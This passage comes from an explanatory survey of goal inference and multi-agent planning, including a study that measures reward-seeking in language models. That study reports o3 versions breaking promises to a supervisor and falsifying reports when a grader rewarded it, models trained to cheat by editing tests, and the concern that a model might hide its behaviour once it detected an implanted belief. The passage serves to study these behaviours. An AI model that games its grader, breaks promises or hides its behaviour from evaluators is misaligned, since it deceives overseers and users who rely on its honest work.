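The first theorem is exact, but the result about simplicity is less so, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the right pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. The claim also applies only when behaviour is the sole evidence. If the second robot's manufacturer has published its planner, the courier can rule out many reward functions.

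Without such information, the observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation cannot supply. The softmax rule is one. It works well when mistakes are random, but it can go badly wrong when they are systematic. Suppose an old map takes the second robot past the charger on every trip, making its route two steps longer. Under a softmax choice between the two routes with β = 1, the probability that a robot with no interest in the charger would take the detour ten times in a row is less than one in a billion. The observer would conclude that the robot likes visiting the charger.

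A more detailed planner can avoid this. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers an agent's preferences together with specific biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or overvaluing the near future. Another approach learns the planner from examples, assuming it is close to the softmax one. If the agent is known to be optimal, watching it in a rich enough range of environments also removes most of the ambiguity. The remaining ambiguity, such as whether all the rewards are multiplied by ten, doesn't affect the agent's choices. People often agree about when someone is behaving irrationally, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions a designer could try to write down.

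### Recovering a model of the world from choices

An observer who chooses an agent's goal can infer more about its beliefs. If the courier could ask the second robot to find Ana, the room the robot chose would reveal where it thinks she is. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea further by deriving the environment from a policy and its goals. By comparison, planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, and inverse planning derives a goal from a policy and an environment.

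The agent takes a goal as input and chooses its actions accordingly. It can see the full state of its environment, which has finitely many states, each reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "eventually reach the door, then be in the room at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The length of the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*. The agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

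Suppose a door opens with probability 0.8 when a robot pushes it, and an examiner wants to learn this probability from the second robot's choices. The examiner offers that robot two tasks, each of which requires it to push the door ten times and return to the door after every push.

- Task 1 succeeds if the door opens at most r times.
- Task 2 succeeds if the door opens more than r times.

The robot's first action commits it to one of the tasks, and the examiner repeats the offer for each r from 0 to 10. Task 2 is better at r = 7, with a 68% chance of success, and task 1 is better at r = 8, with a 62% chance. A robot that always picks the task more likely to succeed therefore switches at r = 8, and the examiner estimates the probability as 8/10. The switch happens at the median number of openings, so more pushes give a finer estimate. The examiner needs only the robot's first action in each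 case, so nobody has to push the door.

If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door and goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.057 if the robot always achieves the best possible chance of success, and at most 0.18 if δ is 0.9. We can still learn a lot from a robot that usually fails, provided that it handles long enough goals. For a rare transition with probability 0.001, however, the bound at δ = 0 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about that transition.

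The result requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the immediate next state even if its choices place no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, not how much better it is than the others.

They also tested a simplified procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. This error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

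The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. It does not show whether the agent uses this information to plan, or where the agent stores it. The reconstruction is also of the true environment, not the agent's beliefs about it. If the second robot thinks that the door opens only half the time, it will choose badly, and the bound for its actual failure rate will be looser. However, the same queries recover the robot's own model if the examiner assumes that the robot is competent by the standards of that model. They would then reveal a belief that Ana has moved, but only if the robot actually adopts the goals it receives.

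Cifuentes extended the theorem in February 2026 to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that chose between the two tasks by coin toss would already achieve half the best possible chance. For any fixed failure rate below one half, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Even an agent with poor sensors must reveal its environment, because the tasks have no deadline. Random movement is therefore enough to finish the ten pushes, and no amount of skill improves the robot's chances after the first choice, which depends only on how often the door opens. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking longer might make the result false, and that the result does not hold in general for goals about observations. The result therefore shows less about real robots, which do have deadlines, than its statement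 suggests.

Cifuentes also found simpler queries. The robot chooses between making the door open r times in a row, which has probability Pʳ, and having it stay shut s times in a row, which has probability (1 − P)ˢ. With s = 1, a robot that knows the door will choose the openings for r = 7 but not for r = 8, which places P between 0.797 and 0.812. The error of this method falls in proportion to (log n)/n. The robot also has to handle far fewer goals well. Each goal offers a choice between at most two sequences, so the number of goals grows exponentially with n, rather than doubly exponentially as in the original theorem.

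In these proofs, the examiner knows the agent's exact choice for every query. Levine asks, as an open problem for a related theorem about causal models, how many trials an examiner would need if each trial returned only one sampled action.

### Changing a language model's beliefs to expose its goal

The problem of Ana and Ben also arises with language models. Developers train them partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated *grader* scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to get high scores from the grader will behave the same way as long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers intend.

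*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Højmark and colleagues train the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that treat the new belief as a fact. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy. Telling the model about the grader in a prompt would be simpler, but capable models may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

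Changing only the belief about the grader did not work. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which European law favoured a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must favour the style too, and adopted it. The final method therefore uses two parties with opposing preferences.

1. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature f, such as single quotation marks in code, and that another party prefers the opposite.
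2. A second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers measure how often each one produces f.

If R₁ and R₂ are the two rates, the gap is

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, since the original model already favoured the grader, but it means the sign of a single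 gap is not fully reliable.

They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The average gap in favour of the grader across 14 sets of coding tasks was larger in the latest version than in the earliest, whichever party they compared the grader with. The gaps between pairs of other parties changed much less, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

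Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its task only by using the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

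In log-odds, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It became honest when it believed that the grader would reward honesty, but believing that the leadership wanted honesty had little effect. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports.

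Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one coding-style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned this kind of cheating, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than one way to cheat.

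The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. The method also compares only the parties the researchers thought to include, and something else might influence the model more. It does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training. Both would side with the grader here, but the second might stop once the grader could no longer affect it.

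The method also depends on the documents changing the intended belief and nothing else. If some documents are more convincing than others, the results could favour one party, although this would not explain why the gap grew between versions that read the same documents. The researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and the models sometimes failed to recall the new beliefs during a task. If a new model showed no gap, it might be indifferent to the grader, or it might not have adopted the belief. A more capable model might notice that someone had implanted the belief and hide how it would otherwise behave.

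## Agents that act together, with shared or separate goals

The courier could only guess at the goals of the other company's robot. Suppose its own company now buys a second courier, so that the two, one red and one blue, can carry crates too heavy for either alone. They have the same goal, and each knows that they share it, but they see different things.

### One reward and separate observations

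A *decentralised POMDP* describes such a team. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2000) defines it by changing the ordinary POMDP in three ways.

- Each agent i has its own actions and its own observations, Ωᵢ.
- The transition probabilities, the observation probabilities and the single reward R(s, a₁, …, aₘ) depend on what all m agents do.
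- Each agent has a *local policy*, which chooses its action from its own observation history alone.

The designer looks for the combination of local policies, or *joint policy*, with the highest expected reward. The designer can compute the joint policy centrally, but each agent follows its own local policy separately.

Suppose the crate's recipient is equally likely to be in room A or room B. Each courier takes one private badge reading, which is right 80% of the time, and then heads for A, heads for B or returns the crate. The team gets +10 for the right room, −20 for the wrong one, 0 for returning the crate, and −5 if the couriers choose different actions. If each follows its own reading, both are right 64% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they disagree 32% of the time. The expected reward is 6.4 − 0.8 − 1.6 = 4.0, and no other pair of local policies does better. If the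 couriers could compare readings first, they would return the crate whenever the readings differed, and the expected reward would rise to 5.6.

A single courier could choose its action from its own belief about the room. Here the red courier's best action also depends on what the blue courier is about to do, which depends on a reading the red courier hasn't seen. A belief based on both readings would be enough to choose both actions, but neither courier can compute it.

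Nair and Tambe (2005), in *Hybrid BDI-POMDP Framework for Multiagent Teaming*, point out that an agent in a team can't run the usual belief update, because its observations depend partly on teammates' actions that it doesn't know about. It could track probabilities for its teammates' histories as well, much as an agent with nested beliefs does, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

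### Why a second agent makes planning so much harder

Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding an optimal joint policy over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, though the solutions may be exponentially long. The problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, which remains unproven for ordinary POMDPs. Any exact algorithm probably needs doubly exponential time in the worst case.

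The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to fill an n-by-n grid with tiles, given a required tile for one corner and rules about which tiles may sit side by side. Because n is written in binary, a short description can specify a very large grid.

1. The environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent.
2. Each agent names a tile for its position.
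3. The reward is 0 if the answers are compatible and −1 otherwise. Agents shown the same position must name the same tile, neighbouring tiles must fit, and the corner must have its required tile.

The agents can expect a reward of 0 only if both have memorised the same valid tiling of the whole grid. If they could talk, they would only need to find two tiles that suit their two positions, which is easy. The puzzle is hard because neither agent knows the other's position.

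Bernstein and colleagues also show that, with three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even when the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. They add a third agent that observes everything but cannot act or communicate, so the others cannot use what it observes. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that the problem is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, and attributes the increase in complexity from PSPACE to NEXP to the lack of a common belief state.

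If the agents can share every observation instantly and without penalty, they all have the same history and can compute the same belief. The team's decision problem is then an ordinary POMDP whose actions are combinations of individual actions, and it is again in PSPACE. Nair, Tambe and Marsella also found that some conditions on communication and observation greatly reduce the complexity of a related team model.

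Sharing readings occasionally also makes planning easier. With four actions, two possible readings and four steps, each courier has 4¹⁵ local policies, or about a billion, so there are about 10¹⁸ pairs. If the couriers exchange all their readings after two steps, they can plan the remaining two from a common belief. Each two-step stretch then has only 64² = 4,096 pairs of policies for each belief it might start from. But if messages carry a penalty, each courier must also decide when to send one. The general problem is then as hard as before, since a large enough penalty has the same effect as having no channel.

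### Joint commitment

A decentralised POMDP fixes the agents' reward in advance, whereas BDI theorists asked what keeps a team acting together when its members can drop goals. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give the example of two drivers, one leading the other home. Both intend the trip, and both know this. If the leader realises he doesn't know the way, he has no reason to keep his intention, and nothing stops him from speeding off. The arrangement can also fail when neither driver has changed his mind. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way and drive on.

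Their remedy extends the persistent goal, the individual commitment of Cohen and Levesque's earlier theory. Let MB(φ) mean that both agents believe φ, both believe that both believe it, and so on. A *joint persistent goal* to bring about p, for the reason q, requires three things:

- MB(¬p);
- mutual belief that both agents want p to become true;
- mutual belief that both have p as a *weak goal*, which lasts until MB(p), MB(□¬p) or MB(¬q).

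An agent has p as a weak goal if it is still pursuing p, if it believes p is already true and wants to make this mutually believed, or if it believes p can never become true and wants to make that mutually believed. Weak goals are needed because an agent that privately discovers p is impossible can't keep pursuing it, but can still be obliged to tell its partner.

Suppose the red courier is carrying a table top to room A and the blue courier is carrying the legs. Their joint goal is to deliver the table as long as the order stands. The sender cancels the order, but only the red courier hears about it.

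1. The red courier now believes that the goal is impossible and stops pursuing it.
2. It adopts a new persistent goal, to make the cancellation mutually believed, and sends the blue courier a message.
3. Until the message arrives, the blue courier keeps going. This is reasonable, because it can rely on its partner to tell it if the work becomes pointless.
4. Once the cancellation is mutually believed, both are free to take other jobs.

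If the couriers had only individual commitments, the red one could leave after step 1, and the blue one would wait outside room A with four table legs.

The result depends on how the designer writes the goal. If p is "the table is in room A", a cancellation removes the reason q but doesn't make p impossible, and the definition of a weak goal doesn't cover that case. A strict reading then requires the red courier to keep delivering until both believe the order is cancelled, but doesn't require it to report the cancellation. Nair and Tambe's team plans avoid this gap by including irrelevance, as well as success and impossibility, in the conditions for ending a plan.

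### Agreement over an unreliable channel

Levesque and colleagues assume that the agents can always reach the correct mutual belief. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows how strong this assumption is. It examines *common knowledge*, which has infinitely many levels, as mutual belief does, but also requires the fact to be true.

Suppose messages between the couriers sometimes get lost. When the red courier's message arrives, both know about the cancellation, but the red courier doesn't know that the blue one knows. If the blue courier sends an acknowledgement and it arrives, the red courier knows this too, but the blue courier can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived. Each further message that arrives adds one level of knowledge about what the other knows, and common knowledge needs infinitely many levels.

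Agents that must act at exactly the same moment can't guarantee it by exchanging messages that might get lost. Suppose two couriers are holding a crate that will fall if only one lets go, and consider the shortest exchange of messages that would make it safe to let go. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so the sender must let go either way. The other courier must then let go even if the message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so a shorter exchange would have worked. This contradiction shows that no such exchange exists. Computer scientists call this the *coordinated attack problem*, after a version with two army divisions that can win only by attacking together.

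Halpern and Moses prove that agents can't attain common knowledge whenever communication isn't guaranteed. Strictly speaking, practical systems can't attain it, because it requires perfectly simultaneous events. In many cases, agents can still attain weaker states, such as agreement that everyone will reach eventually or within a fixed time.

Eventual agreement is enough for the cancelled table because the couriers don't have to stop at the same time. According to Nair and Tambe, practical BDI systems treat a fact as mutually believed once an agent privately believes that all its teammates believe it. So the red courier needs only one acknowledgement from the blue courier. If each message and each acknowledgement independently gets through 90% of the time, the red courier receives an acknowledgement within three attempts with probability 1 − 0.19³, or 99.3%, and the blue courier remains uninformed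 in one case in a thousand.

### SharedPlans

Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, model teamwork without a separate joint attitude. In their SharedPlans theory, agents have a collaborative plan when they mutually believe in a recipe for the job, which may be incomplete, and have individual or shared plans for its parts. Each agent must also intend *that* the group succeed and *that* its partners manage their own parts. The blue courier can't intend *to* carry the table top, because the red courier is doing that, but it can intend *that* the top arrive, so it should avoid blocking the lift when its partner needs to use it.

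The two theories give an agent different reasons to report a problem. Under a joint persistent goal, an agent that finds the goal impossible must tell its partner. In SharedPlans, a courier that can't do its part still intends that the table be delivered, so it tells its partner if it thinks this will help. If it also gives up that intention, it has a reason to report only if it has some other obligation to the group. SharedPlans covers more of the planning, including unfinished recipes and work that the group contracts out, but the joint persistent goal gives a firmer guarantee that no agent will wait for a partner that has quit.

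### Choosing roles for a BDI team

Neither theory provides a way to assign roles in a team when things may go wrong. Nair and Tambe address this by combining the two traditions, as other hybrids do for single agents. They use a BDI team plan to fix almost everything the agents do once they have roles, and a decentralised POMDP to score the possible role assignments.

In their first domain, helicopters must carry cargo through enemy territory. Some scout up to three routes, and the rest follow with the cargo once a route is safe. Scouts may crash, and the transports may not notice. Six helicopters can be divided among three scouting groups and one transport group in 84 ways. The team plan specifies what each role does and when a transport replaces a lost scout, so the search covers only the 84 allocations. If agents could also choose when to change roles, the problem would again be NEXP-complete.

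Two further ideas from BDI speed up the search. The agents' actions depend on beliefs such as "the last scout has crashed", so policies can be evaluated by belief instead of by full history, which was 12 times faster with seven helicopters. The plan's structure also gives an upper limit on the value of whole groups of allocations. In one case with six helicopters, evaluating a single group ruled out 65 of the 84 allocations.

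With four helicopters, the method chose two scouts and two transports. A method that ignored uncertainty sent one scout and three transports, but fewer transports arrived. The first method also did better when its model had a 25% error in one route's failure rate. In that test, with six helicopters, an average of 2.55 transports arrived, compared with 2.00 for the method that ignored uncertainty.

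The second domain was a simulated city with two fires, five fire engines, five ambulances and five trapped civilians. When most of the civilians were likely to be at the same fire, an average of 1.54 died under the hybrid's allocation. The average was 1.98 for a version that assumed agents could see everything, and 3.52 for the allocation the researchers' team had used in a 2001 competition. Fewer civilians also died under the hybrid's allocation than under those that three researchers chose by hand, although three people are a small sample.

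### When nobody owns the whole job

In a decentralised POMDP, every agent's policy serves the team's reward by definition. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether language models behave this way when each has only part of a job. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the work into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The researchers compared each team with a single agent that did the whole job, usually over about 30 runs per setup.

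In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the data provided, so the agents had to compromise. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught, and teams scored lower than a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't predict the gap from a model's general ability or from its gap on another task.

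Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams tested the finished program on real data less often, so they less often discovered that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. The table shows how much each setup improved the safety score over the basic team across all five models, and how much of that improvement remained after a regression controlled for testing, discovery and attempted repairs.

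| Setup | Improvement | Improvement remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.241 | 0.039 |
| Team with group chat | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| Team with a safety lead | 0.264 | 0.064 |
| Team with a safety document | 0.152 | 0.144 |
| Team with both lead and document | 0.318 | 0.120 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any module. The manager's document set out safety requirements for everyone, and seems to have worked differently, by making the coders more cautious within their own modules. Only using the safety lead and the document together reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level on this task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably do so, even when their instructions emphasised safety.

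In SharedPlans terms, the coders behaved as if they intended to finish their modules but did not intend that the whole system be safe. Coders in the basic team also had no way to communicate with each other, but adding a group chat helped only some models. Joint commitment requires both a way to communicate and agents that treat the team's failure as their own concern.

The regression is only suggestive because the researchers did not control which runs included testing, and another language model judged the transcripts. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

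### When each agent has its own reward

A *partially observable stochastic game* is a decentralised POMDP in which each agent i has its own reward function Rᵢ. Usually no joint policy is best for every agent, so game theorists look for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

In the earlier example, the courier and the other company's robot can each take the narrow passage or the back stairs. The robot has been collecting letters from boxes on the stairs. Its owner then gives it a new goal, to reach room B before noon.

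| Courier | Robot | Courier's reward | Robot's reward, old goal | Robot's reward, new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passage | passage | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| passage | stairs | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| stairs | passage | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| stairs | stairs | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Under its old goal, the robot takes the stairs whatever the courier does, so the courier's best response is to take the passage. Under its new goal, the robot always takes the passage, so the courier should take the stairs. The courier's goal and its knowledge of the building haven't changed, but the policy that was optimal in the morning now earns it no reward.

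If the courier assigns probability q to the robot having changed its goal, the passage is worth 5(1 − q) and the stairs are worth 3, so the courier should switch to the stairs once q exceeds 0.4. The game's reward functions are fixed, so the designer has to include the robot's current goal in the hidden state, as with the sender's wishes earlier. A joint commitment would oblige the robot to announce the change, but nothing in this game does. The robot still has a reason to announce it here, because its reward rises from 4 to 6 if the courier keeps out of the way, but it would keep quiet if its owner wanted to delay the courier.

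*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game as PPAD-complete, even when the game is a single payoff table, so no polynomial-time method is known. A *correlated equilibrium* of such a game, however, can be found in polynomial time. In this kind of equilibrium, a signal such as a traffic light recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying.

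Signals can also help identical agents act differently. A joint policy can assign different actions to different agents, but copies of one model with identical prompts have little to distinguish them. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine language-model agents had up to eight jobs to complete. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs when the agents received no number, 5.12 when all nine received the same number, and 7.25 when each received a different one. A Gemini model also did best with different numbers, but Haiku made the same choice in every condition.

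### One agent for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) examines what happens when language-model agents serve different people. It compares a single coordinator serving everyone with teams in which each user has their own agent. The experiments used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four settings, usually with 20 runs per scenario. The table gives results first for teams whose agents could message each other, then for the coordinator.

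| Setting | Measure | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | share of the best possible value | 30% → 64% | 12% → 32% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | share of the best possible value | 81% → 92% | 78% → 93% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar | urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% → 84.3% | 65.3% → 74.2% |

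In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The study tests the role of communication by having some teams work without messages. Those sharing a computing budget reached only 7% of the best value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without messages than with them, 81.0% against 69.5% on the runs completed under both conditions. The clinic's shared patient notes already let agents pass on information.

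Agents also did not always take into account the messages they were sent. In the personal-assistant setting, the request had been sent to the agent placing the order in 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, but it was in that agent's context in only 47–67%. The researchers then reran failed cases with a check that partly served as an acknowledgement by blocking the order until the agent had read its messages. For Opus 5, the request survived in 73.1% of reruns with the check, compared with 45.5% of reruns without it.

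Teams sometimes failed even when an agent knew the relevant facts. Some clinic patients' details arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book such a patient in time, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts. Among teams sharing the computing budget, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, a pattern that resembles diffusion of responsibility.

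The comparison with a coordinator changes two things at once, since the coordinator has everyone's information and also weighs their requests against each other. The release-deadline setting gives some evidence about which mattered more. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priorities and added a lead who announced which change to drop, teams of both models reached 97% of the best value. Opus 5 teams did about as well without the lead. These agents still worked separately for different users, so they had probably lacked mainly a common ranking of the work. This conclusion is tentative because there were only five runs per scenario.
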